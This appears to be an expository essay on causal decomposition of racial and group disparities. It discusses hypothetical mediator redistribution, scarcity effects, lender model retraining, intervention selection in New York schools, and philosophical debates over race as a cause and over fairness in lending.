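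Permission to use ethnic data to correct a bias does not extend to setting a different standard for each group. EU equality law bans direct discrimination but lets member states take positive action to compensate for disadvantage. The limits on positive action are clearest for sex. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man. If a test is accurate, a score conversion that ranks weaker candidates above stronger ones would face a similar objection. If the test understates one group's skill, an employer could argue that the conversion only corrects the ranking, but it would need evidence of the error.

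## From a hypothetical redistribution to a real program

Yu and Elwert expect most researchers to use their decomposition to explain existing gaps, but they also call it "prescriptive for future interventions". Even without confounding, an estimated reduction can be a poor forecast of a policy's effect. The calculation specifies a new distribution of scores but not how to produce it. It also assumes that colleges, employers and lenders would keep treating each score as they do now.

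### The same scores by different means

Suppose group B scores 10 points lower than group A on a test, on average, and later earns $5 an hour less. Among people in group B with the same background, an extra 10 points goes with $3 more an hour, so redistribution would close $3 of the $5 gap. Suppose also that three programs each raise everyone's score in group B by 10 points, and that a point of lasting skill is worth 30 cents an hour.

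| Program | What the extra 10 points consist of | Gain in hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Test coaching | 1 point of lasting skill, 9 of exam technique | $0.30 |
| Tutoring | 6 points of lasting skill, 4 that fade after the exam | $1.80 |
| Better schools | 10 points of lasting skill, plus contacts worth $1 an hour | $4.00 |

The forecast of $3 is wrong for all three, because it averages over the various ways in which people now come to have high scores. Let k stand for the way a person got her score. If people who got the same score in different ways are otherwise comparable, the average that the analyst observes is

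```
E[Y | m, x, b]  =  Σₖ  E[Y(m, k) | x, b] × P(k | m, x, b)
```

A program replaces this mix with a single version, k. Epidemiologists call this problem "multiple versions of treatment". In the extreme case, a program changes only the recorded score and adds no skill.

The result also depends on which measure is equalized. In Jackson and VanderWeele's data, equalizing test scores would close 66% of the wage gap and equalizing years of schooling only 27%, though either could be described as equalizing education. Years of schooling are easier to change, because a government can raise the school-leaving age but cannot set pupils' scores. However, they count a year at a bad school the same as a year at a good one. The 66% estimate is a reason to look for programs that raise scores, but it doesn't show which programs would work.

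### A few people or a whole society

Smith and colleagues treat redistribution as an intervention on a population. Lundberg prefers a narrower reading, in which a researcher samples some people, changes their treatment and compares the groups within that sample. This makes the assumption of no interference much easier to believe, because sending a hundred more people to college would hardly affect what a degree is worth, while sending everyone might.

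In *The Causal Impact of Segregation on a Disparity*, Lundberg (2025) later applied this reading to jobs and health, asking how much of a health gap between Black and white workers comes from their holding different occupations. The analysis used 2005 to 2020 data from the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey, on 244,224 people aged 25 to 60 who had jobs and reported no disability that limited their work. A year later, 2.7% of the Black workers and 2.2% of the white workers reported such a disability.

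In the hypothetical world, a person's chance of holding an occupation depends only on her education:

```
P(assigned to occupation d | education e)  =  share of all people with education e who hold d
```

Under Lundberg's rule, a worker who did not finish high school gets an occupation drawn at random from those of all such workers, whatever their race. Lundberg did not assign occupations across levels of education because some combinations do not occur in the data, such as high school teachers who never finished high school. The rule therefore leaves in place any segregation that comes from unequal education. It also keeps the number of jobs in each occupation the same, so white workers have to take more of the dangerous jobs.

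Lundberg fitted a separate model for each racial group to predict every person's risk of disability in each occupation. The predictions used the records of people who held that job and adjusted for sex, education, age, self-rated health and whether they were born abroad. Averaging these risks according to the assignment rule reduced the gap between Black and white workers from 0.59 to 0.35 percentage points. Lundberg reports this as a 61% reduction, but the two gaps imply about 41%, and only the lower figure falls within the published 95% interval of 27% to 56%. The 61% is close to the share of the gap that would remain.

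Hispanic workers held more dangerous jobs than white workers, but a smaller share of them, 2.0%, developed disabilities. Reassignment to safer jobs would widen this gap by an estimated 77%, but the interval runs from −10% to 263%.

The main threat to these results is that people in poor health may end up in particular jobs for reasons that the survey's few health questions miss. As a check, Lundberg repeated the analysis with 165,961 people who also reported no difficulty with hearing, vision, memory, walking or everyday tasks. The gap then fell from 0.4 to 0.3 points, which suggests a smaller effect, though rounding makes the comparison rough.

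Lundberg says the result applies to a few individuals and cannot predict what would happen if the whole country desegregated its occupations. If many more white people became roofers, they might use their political influence to win a law requiring better safety harnesses, and roofing would become less dangerous for everyone. The models' estimates of roofing's risks are based on the present workforce, so they would no longer apply.

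One figure in the article goes beyond this limit because it assumes the entire workforce is reassigned. Lundberg multiplies the 0.24-point reduction in the gap by the 19.6 million Black Americans in work and concludes that about 47,000 of them a year would avoid a disability. This treats the whole reduction as a gain for Black workers, although some of it comes from white workers' higher risk. Black workers' own rate falls from 2.7% to 2.6%, which amounts to about 39,000 people at most, allowing for rounding.

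### When places are scarce

Imagine a college with 375 places and 2,000 applicants, half of them from each group. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and average 50 in group A and 40 in group B. The college admits the highest scorers, which puts its cutoff at 55. Tutoring adds 10 points to a pupil's score, but the benefit depends on how many others get it:

| Who in group B gets tutoring | Cutoff | Admitted, tutored B | Admitted, other B | Admitted, A |
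|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pupil | 55.0 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| Half of the group | 57.2 | 23.6% | 4.3% | 23.6% |
| Everyone | 58.9 | 18.8% | – | 18.8% |

Tutoring a single pupil raises that pupil's chance of admission by 24 percentage points. Tutoring everyone in group B raises their average chance by only 12 points, because the cutoff also rises. A calculation that kept the cutoff at 55 would predict 309 admissions from group B. The true number is 188, up from 67, and every additional place would otherwise have gone to an applicant in group A.

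The gap closes completely in both calculations, so an analyst who looked only at the gap would not notice the error. When half of group B gets tutoring, the fixed-cutoff calculation gets the gap wrong too. It predicts 12 points, but the real gap is about 10 because group A's admission rate falls. The pupils in group B who did not get tutoring are worse off than before.

Prakash and colleagues accounted for scarcity in their study of research funding. Each NIH panel discusses only about half of its proposals, so a better score for one can keep another from being discussed. They held each panel's discussion rate at its actual level and assumed that a proposal's score could affect other proposals only in the same panel.

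Their formula for the remaining gap still compares Black applicants' new discussion rate with white applicants' old one, so it leaves out any white applicants who lose their place. This probably matters little at the NIH, because Black researchers submitted less than 22% of all proposals. Their share was 22% in the data, which include all of their proposals but only a sample of those from white researchers. In the college example, where the groups are equally large, leaving out group A's losses would be a serious error.

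### When the lender retrains its model

A lender with no limit on the number of loans it can make may also change its rule after scores change. Suppose its model sorts applicants into three score bands and approves every band in which at least 80% of borrowers repay. The groups are the same size, and the model has no access to group membership.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group A | 20% | 30% | 50% |
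| Share of group B | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Share who repay, both groups | 60% | 85% | 95% |

The model approves people in the middle and high credit score bands, who make up 80% of group A and 50% of group B. A coaching program then teaches people in group B how to raise their scores, but it doesn't make them any more likely to repay. It moves 30% of the group from the low band to the middle one and another 30% from the middle band to the high one. Group B now has the same score distribution as group A, so the model approves 80% of both groups, matching the prediction from the hypothetical redistribution.

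But everyone from group B in the middle band used to be in the low band, and only 60% of them repay. Across both groups, the middle band's repayment rate falls to 72.5%. When the lender retrains the model on the new loans, the model stops approving that band. It approves high scorers, who make up half of each group, because 92% of them still repay.

The gap has closed, but group B's approval rate is back at 50%, and the model approves the same people from group B as it did before the coaching. Group A's rate has fallen from 80% to 50%, and the lender now turns away middle scorers from group A, 85% of whom would have repaid.

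If the model also used applicants' addresses, and these revealed their group, it could learn to reject middle scorers from group B only. Approval rates would then return to 80% and 50%. If the program had instead helped people pay down their debts, and the new middle and high scorers repaid as often as the old ones, both groups would keep an approval rate of 80% after retraining.

### Choosing among feasible actions

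An analyst can start from a list of actions someone could actually take, instead of a target distribution. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021) presents a method for finding the combination of such actions that reduces a gap the most within a budget. The method can account for the effects an action in one place has on people elsewhere.

In one illustration, an employer wants more balanced job applications from two gender groups at two universities. Currently, 8% of one group and 16% of the other apply. The employer can afford one booth at a career fair, and students from either university can attend both fairs. A booth at the first university would produce about 88 applications, up from 54, but leave the gap at 8 percentage points. A booth at the second would produce only 79 but narrow the gap to 6 points. The choice therefore depends on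 whether the employer wants the most applicants or a smaller disparity.

The larger example uses data on 490 New York City public schools in the 2017–18 school year. About 25% of Black, Hispanic and Native American students took a college entrance exam, compared with 33% of white and 40% of Asian students. The hypothetical program pays for calculus teachers at up to 100 schools. Students can also take calculus at any of the five nearest schools, but they benefit less the farther away the school is.

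Let zᵢ be 1 if school i gets a teacher and 0 otherwise, and let μₖ(z) be the predicted share of group k that takes an exam. The method solves

```
minimize    Σ  | μₖ(z) − μₗ(z) |     over all pairs of groups k, l
subject to  Σ  zᵢ ≤ 100
```

Bynum and colleagues compared the solution with an earlier method that looks for the largest total benefit:

| How the 100 schools are chosen | Sum of gaps | Change in overall exam-taking |
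|---|---|---|
| No funding | 1.429 | – |
| Smallest sum of gaps | 1.386 | +0.66% |
| Smallest sum of gaps, no group worse off | 1.394 | +0.85% |
| Largest total benefit | 1.435 | +0.97% |

Maximizing the total benefit slightly widens the gaps, while minimizing the gaps loses about a third of the benefit. The program pays for teachers at a fifth of the schools. Under the plan that minimizes the gaps, the average gap across all 21 pairs of the seven racial and ethnic groups falls from about 6.8 to 6.6 percentage points, a 3% reduction.

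The first plan also lowers exam-taking among multiracial students by 1.35%, which helps explain why Bynum and colleagues added the condition that no group may be made worse off. The result depends on how the analyst defines the groups. When Bynum and colleagues divided each racial group by gender, the method picked a noticeably different set of schools.

The method still requires an estimate of each action's effect. Here a regression estimates the effect of offering calculus by comparing schools with and without it, adjusting for their racial mix, number of counselors and other advanced courses. Schools that offer calculus may differ in many other ways, so the predicted gains could be too large. Bynum and colleagues present the example as an illustration and do not test how sensitive its results are to hidden confounding. But their method requires the analyst to specify an action, its cost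 and the people it would reach, while redistribution requires none of these.

### Testing a program

A trial can show how a particular program affects a disparity, but only if someone measures the gap between groups. *Centering Equity in Evidence‐Informed Decision Making* points out that evaluations of programs for disadvantaged groups often measure the improvement in the targeted group without checking whether the gap narrowed. That improvement is enough to show a narrower gap only if outcomes for everyone else stay the same.

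Suppose a clinic program for all patients reduces uncontrolled blood pressure from 46% to 38% in group B and from 40% to 30% in group A. Group B is clearly better off, but the gap has grown from 6 to 8 percentage points. *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions* proposes methods for such trials, motivated by one called the RICH LIFE Project. Analysts estimate each racial group's average outcome with and without the program, then compare the two gaps:

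```
effect on the gap  =  (gap with the program) − (gap without it)
```

To test a redistribution estimate, a trial would have to measure the mediator as well as the outcome. Researchers could then see whether the program equalized the mediator across groups and whether the gap in outcomes shrank as much as predicted.

Two experiments on NIH reviewing, summarized by Prakash and colleagues, tested the first of these steps. One removed applicants' names from 1,200 proposals, 400 of them from Black researchers, and halved the difference between Black and white applicants' average preliminary scores. The other changed the names on 48 otherwise identical proposals to suggest a different race, and found little or no difference in scores. If the first result is right, hiding names would be a practical way to narrow the gap in scores. But halving that gap would not necessarily halve the gap in how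 often proposals are discussed, because only proposals near the cutoff for discussion would move across it.

The NIH chose a different reform, partly to reduce the influence of applicants' reputations. Since January 2025, reviewers have recorded only whether the researcher and the research environment are appropriate or have gaps, instead of rating each from 1 to 9. Prakash and colleagues simulated the change by converting good ratings under the old system to 1 and all others to 5.

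The simulation used two opposite assumptions about how reviewers combine their ratings into an overall score, because the actual method was unknown. Under the first, the ratings of the researcher and environment had little influence once the simulation accounted for the ratings of the proposal, so the reform changed almost nothing. Under the second, the result depended on how strict reviewers were. The gap was widest when a researcher needed an old rating of 1 or 2 to count as appropriate, because most white applicants had such ratings and far fewer Black applicants did. With the cutoffs that best matched past discussion rates, neither assumption produced a substantial change. The simulation also assumes that reviewers behave as they did under the old system, and data from the new system could test this.

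## Disputes over race as a cause, the choice of target and justified differences

Even if trials confirmed the predicted effects of redistribution, some objections would remain about what race is, whether explaining a gap justifies it, and which group should have to change.

### Is a mediator separate from race?

The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann hold that race consists partly of the social facts that causal diagrams treat as its effects. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

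1. Being Black in the United States consists partly in having a certain social position, which includes where people tend to live, what jobs they can get and what others expect of them.
2. A diagram that shows neighborhood or occupation as a mediator treats it as something separate from race.
3. The "direct effect" that remains after an analyst removes the mediators is therefore not the effect of race.

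Hu illustrates the problem in Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) with two diagrams of race and wages. One has a single arrow from race to wages. The other adds a point for a worker's position in a racially divided labor market. People who agree on all the causal facts can still draw different diagrams because they disagree about what to leave in the background, just as someone explaining a fire mentions the match but not the oxygen.

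Suppose Black workers earn $6 an hour less than white workers, and $4 of this comes from the divided labor market. The direct effect of race is $6 in a simple diagram that omits the labor market and $2 in one that includes it as a mediator. An analyst who keeps adding mediators can reduce the direct effect to zero and so remove the basis for any complaint of discrimination. In a 2019 essay for Phenomenal World, Hu criticized path-specific fairness for still switching race on and off at the top of a diagram. *Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) reports Kohler-Hausmann's conclusion that race cannot be an "isolated treatment" and that no treatment effect of race can define discrimination.

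Redistribution avoids much of this objection because it changes only the mediator and does not estimate a direct effect. In the wage example, if Black workers held the same mix of positions in the labor market as white workers, the gap would shrink by $4, whether or not those positions are part of race. The objection does apply to calling the other $2 "discrimination". It also applies to the New York mortgage study, which treated its remainder as a lower bound on direct discrimination.

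The calculation still requires that a person in group B can have a mediator value typical of group A. Leavitt defends this assumption by arguing that people assign race by descent, actual or presumed. A white man arrested in a poor, mostly Black neighborhood is still white, even if his presence there is unexpected.

A change to a whole society is harder to defend this way. If living in poorer neighborhoods is part of what it means to be Black, then ending that pattern would change that meaning, and employers might start to treat Black workers differently. The calculation would not capture this because it keeps each group's link between mediator and outcome fixed. The problem hardly arises when an intervention reaches only a few people.

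### One experiment, two effects of race

Leavitt reanalyzed an experiment to show how much can depend on whether an analyst treats a trait as part of race. In the 2024 experiment, Zárate and colleagues asked Hispanic adults in the United States to rate a hypothetical state legislator after hearing him speak. The introduction described him as either Josh Martin, who is white, or Josué Martínez, who is Latino. One version of the speech was entirely in English. Two others included two sentences of Spanish, spoken with an American accent in one version and a native accent in the other. One voice actor recorded every version, and the experiment used the same recordings for both legislators.

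The ratings ran from 0 to 1 and combined trust, liking, willingness to vote for the candidate and a sense that he would represent the listener. For the two Spanish versions, the averages were:

| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the white candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Rating of the Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Accent used by real white candidates | 96% | 4% |
| Accent used by real Hispanic candidates | 17% | 83% |

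The last two rows describe 49 white and 77 Hispanic candidates who advertised in Spanish when running for the US House of Representatives between 2010 and 2018.

If both candidates have the same mix of accents, the effect of being Hispanic is −0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.03. If each instead has the mix of accents found among real candidates from his group, the Hispanic candidate leads by 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15). Leavitt argues that both figures are causal effects of race, because the experiment randomly assigned race and accent. Choosing between them requires deciding whether a native accent is part of being a Hispanic candidate.

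Redistribution should have the same result whether one says the listeners favored a Hispanic candidate or an accent. Hispanic candidates have an average rating of 0.60 and white candidates 0.50, a gap of 0.10. Giving Hispanic candidates the white candidates' mix of accents would lower their average to 0.50 and close the whole gap.

The experiment also provides some support for Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, because speech affected which race listeners perceived. When the white candidate spoke Spanish with a native accent, 35% of listeners took him for Hispanic, compared with 8% when he spoke only English. The lack of any preference at equal accents holds only for the Spanish versions. In English, listeners rated a candidate they perceived as Hispanic an estimated 0.14 higher than one they perceived as white.

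### When the same score means different things

Changing only the mediator can still misrepresent a gap if the same score means different things in the two groups. Suppose both groups have an average skill of 50, but a test understates group B's skill by 10 points, so group A averages 50 on the test and group B averages 40. Employers pay $10 an hour plus 30 cents for each point of skill, but pay group B $3 an hour less than equally skilled members of group A. Average hourly pay is $25 in group A and $22 in group B.

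At any given test score, members of group B are 10 points more skilled than members of group A. The extra skill is worth $3, exactly enough to offset the discrimination, so the groups earn the same at every score. Redistribution therefore closes the whole gap, and an analyst might blame low scores for a gap that comes entirely from discrimination. The forecast that redistribution would close the gap could still be right. If everyone in group B gained 10 points of skill, their pay would match group A's, but they would need an average skill of 60 to earn what group A earns with 50.

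Epidemiologists have long discussed this problem. Kaufman, Millikan and colleagues (2000) warned in a letter to the *American Journal of Epidemiology* that measures of social status are not comparable across racial groups. Two people of different races may, for instance, have the same income but very different savings. They also warned that badly measured mediators can make race appear to have an effect when it has none.

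Suppose employers do not discriminate and the test is right on average, so group B really is 10 points less skilled and earns $3 less. Suppose a fifth of the variation in scores within each group is random error. Two people in the same group whose scores differ by 10 points then differ in skill by only 8 points on average, and in pay by $2.40. Redistributing scores therefore closes $2.40 of the $3 gap, and the other 60 cents look like an effect of race. *Socioeconomic Status and Health in Blacks and Whites* (1997) lists measurement error and crude categories among the reasons gaps can remain after researchers adjust for social status.

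### The 2014 exchange

VanderWeele and Robinson's article appeared in *Epidemiology* in 2014 with two commentaries. Jay Kaufman, the first author of the letter on social status, wrote one. The philosopher Clark Glymour and the epidemiologist Maria Glymour wrote the other. In the background was an argument that the article had tried to sidestep:

1. A cause must be something that an intervention could change.
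2. No intervention could change a person's race.
3. Race is therefore not a cause.

Glymour and Glymour rejected the conclusion in their commentary "Race and Sex Are Causes". Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, had already argued that the case against race as a cause rests on two false premises, and that explaining racial discrimination requires assuming that race is a cause.

Kaufman's title, "Race: Ritual, Regression, and Reality", refers to a different concern, the routine use of race in regressions. His main complaints about that practice, set out in the 2000 letter, were that researchers had not defined the race effects they wanted to estimate and had adjusted for inadequate measures of social status.

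In reply, VanderWeele and Robinson restated their aims, chiefly to give a causal interpretation that did not involve changing anyone's race. The title of their reply, "Upon What to Intervene?", is a question about policy, not about the nature of race.

Redistribution gives the same number whether or not Glymour and Glymour are right. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, a 2017 commentary, calls the controversy "something of a storm in a teacup" as far as epidemiology is concerned. It accepts the general claim that race can cause an outcome, but recommends more care with numerical claims, such as the claim that a group of white people would have had a 20% lower risk of a disease had they been Afro-Caribbean.

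Kaufman's objections about measurement are more serious for redistribution because they affect the estimate itself. VanderWeele and Robinson's interpretation gives the estimate a clear meaning, but it does not make a year of schooling or a given income equivalent in the two groups.

Philosophers have since looked for positions between the two sides. Woodward (2026), in *Race as a Cause*, argues that claims about race as a cause are often unclear and would replace them with claims about the specific economic and social mechanisms that disadvantage people. Woodward shares some objections with Hu and other critics but defends causal analysis as central to addressing racial inequality. Redistribution fits this advice because it requires the analyst to name a mechanism. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* also treats race as causally complicated but holds that well-designed experiments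 can test for at least some kinds of discrimination.

### Explained and justified gaps

The explained part of a gap may reflect past discrimination, so a bank that traces 18 points of a 28-point gap to credit scores has not justified those 18 points.

The epidemiologist Jay S. Kaufman's recent book makes a similar point about statistical adjustment in general. In *Jay S. Kaufman on The Race Variable*, he says that adjusting for a factor "excuses" any difference that comes from it. His example is a 2025 study of American emergency patients. Staff both restrained and sedated 1.9% of Black patients and 1.0% of white patients, so the odds were about 90% higher for Black patients. After the study adjusted for age, sex, weight, location, urban or rural setting, and alcohol or drug use, the odds were only 30% higher.

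Each adjustment needs its own justification. Staff may have good reason to treat an intoxicated patient differently, but if they are quicker to restrain people in certain neighborhoods, adjusting for location could hide part of what Black patients are complaining about.

Knowing why a trait predicts an outcome can help decide whether using it is justified. *Context is all you need*, a 2026 paper on bias in clinical AI, contrasts two patterns that a medical model might learn. Sickle cell disease is more common among Black patients because of inheritance, while Black patients receive less pain relief because of what clinicians believe about them. Without the injustice, only the sickle cell pattern would remain. The paper concludes that discriminatory treatment explains an association but doesn't justify using it. Even for sickle cell disease, it recommends finding out a patient's genotype instead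 of relying on race.

Decision-makers can reply that a qualification or need may be relevant whatever its cause. A patient whose high blood pressure comes from a life of poverty needs medication as much as one who inherited the condition. A borrower who cannot afford her mortgage payments may lose her house, even if she could have afforded them on fair wages. Ignoring such facts can further harm people who have already suffered discrimination.

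Health researchers have built this reply into their definitions. In 2002 the US Institute of Medicine defined disparities in care to exclude differences due to clinical needs, patients' preferences and the appropriateness of treatment. According to Leavitt, McGuire and colleagues applied this idea by equalizing health status across racial groups while leaving differences in socioeconomic status in place, an early form of allowability.

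The objection and the reply are compatible, because a justified decision can still pass on an unjust disadvantage. A bank may be right to refuse an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying, while the government or a former employer owes her help with the debts that made her less likely to repay. The refusal is harder to justify if the bank's own overcharging caused those debts. It is also harder to justify if the score predicts repayment poorly, since the reply applies only to relevant qualifications.

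Even the standard test for hiring discrimination depends on a judgment of relevance. Researchers send employers identical résumés under names such as Jamal and Greg. They match the applicants' qualifications but not their favorite colors, because employers should not care about favorite colors. The Phenomenal World essay uses this example to argue that deciding who counts as "similarly situated" is a moral question. In court, experts compare Black and white people who are alike in every "relevant" respect, so the outcome of a case can depend on which characteristics count as relevant.

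### Whose scores should be the target?

The choice of target raises a related objection:

1. Redistribution usually gives group B the scores of group A and leaves group A and the decision rule as they are.
2. This treats group A's scores as normal and group B's as a shortfall.
3. Anyone who turns the calculation into policy will therefore tend to expect group B to change, even if the rule or group A's advantages are the real problem.

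Nothing in the arithmetic requires this target, and group B's scores could also rise because schools or lenders changed what they do. The lender with three score bands shows how the alternatives compare. As before, group A has the better scores, and within each band the lender approves group B's applicants 10 points less often. Assume that the two groups are the same size:

| What changes | Approval, A | Approval, B | Gap |
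|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59% | 31% | 28 |
| Group B gets group A's scores | 59% | 49% | 10 |
| Both groups get the pooled distribution | 50% | 40% | 10 |
| Group A gets group B's scores | 41% | 31% | 10 |
| Everyone in the low band moves to the middle | 65% | 46% | 19 |
| The lender gives group B group A's approval rate in each band | 59% | 41% | 18 |

Three of the targets leave the same gap but affect people very differently. The pooled distribution treats neither group as the norm, but half of the reduction in the gap comes from refusing more applicants from group A. A pooled target also gives more weight to the larger group. If group A made up 80% of applicants, the pooled distribution would be closer to group A's, and the approval rates would be about 55% and 45%.

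Setting a minimum score for everyone helps both groups and uses neither as a standard, but it closes less of the gap. Changing the lender's rule requires nothing from applicants and closes 10 points of the gap. If the lender also made group B's scores the same as group A's, the gap would disappear. The best reason for the usual target is that it closes much of the gap without lowering anyone's approval rate, at least if loans are not scarce.

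An analyst who chooses the advantaged group must still decide which of its members to use. Jessica's *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML...* (2023), a statistics blog post, quotes an example from Hu in which Jamal, a Black pupil, has a grade average of 3.7. His white counterpart could be a pupil at the same school with a 3.7, or with a 3.9 after an adjustment for the school's racial gap in grades. The counterpart could also be a pupil at a mostly white school nearby with a 3.82, after an adjustment for the national gap.

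Redistribution involves a similar choice, although it does not require finding Jamal's counterpart. The target could be the grades of white pupils at his school or across the country. In Hu's example the gap is 0.20 for the school target and 0.12 for the national one, so the school target would require a rise two-thirds larger.

### The burden of reaching approval

Two groups can have equal approval rates even when rejected applicants in one group are further from approval than those in the other. Suppose a lender with a score cutoff of 700 approves half of each group. If the rejected applicants average 680 in group A and 640 in group B, those in group B need to gain three times as many points on average.

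*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) measures this burden as the smallest set of feasible changes that would get an applicant approved, weighted by the effort each change takes. In mortgage data, rejected women needed more effort than rejected men, even when the model satisfied standard fairness criteria that compare approvals or errors.

Fang and colleagues then changed the model instead of the applicants, penalizing it during training for differences in effort between women and men. This cut the gap by more than half with modest changes in the model's predictions. Another version accounted for how one change can cause others, as when a higher income lowers an applicant's debt ratio. It cut the gap by more than 90%, but expected losses on loans rose. The lender's risk-adjusted return fell in both versions but stayed positive.

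These results show that a lender can take on some of the burden itself. But effort in them is a calculated distance that depends on weights the researchers assign, so it does not measure how hard applicants would actually find the changes.

### Rival causal models of the same loans

People who agree on a target may still draw different causal diagrams. In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez (2026) simulated two loan officers who assess the same 300 applicants from a German credit dataset. Their causal models include gender, age, finances, loan terms and credit risk, and differ by one arrow, because only one officer believes that gender affects credit risk directly. Each approves applicants with at least a 70% predicted chance of being a good risk.

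| Officer's model | Women approved | Men approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow from gender to credit risk | 24.0% | 83.3% | 59.4 points |
| No such arrow | 43.8% | 60.8% | 17.0 points |

The officers disagree about 65 applicants, or 21.7%. Accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer either model. When one good risk and one bad risk are picked at random, the model with the arrow ranks the good one higher 56.3% of the time and the other model does so 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

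The cutoff probably exaggerates the disagreement. About 70% of the applicants were good risks, so weak models will place many predictions close to 70%, where a small shift changes the decision. When Álvarez set everyone's gender to the same value in both models, the distributions of predicted probabilities were only about 0.04 apart on average, by a standard measure of distance.

In redistribution, an analyst who leaves out the arrow from group to decision, and any other path that bypasses the score, assumes that both groups have the same approval rate at each score. This makes the residual disparity zero regardless of the data. The usual formula avoids this assumption by using group B's own approval rates.

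Álvarez treats the two models as competing worldviews and does not try to identify a true one. This suits disputes about which differences are fair, but whether women repay as often as men with the same finances is partly a question of fact. The dataset is too small to answer that question. The estimated direct effect of gender was 0.383 on the model's scale, and the 95% interval included a value of almost zero. Better data might narrow that interval, but they could not settle whether a native accent is part of being Hispanic. For such choices, Leavitt suggests that researchers either report results under several definitions of the effect of race or commit to one and defend it.
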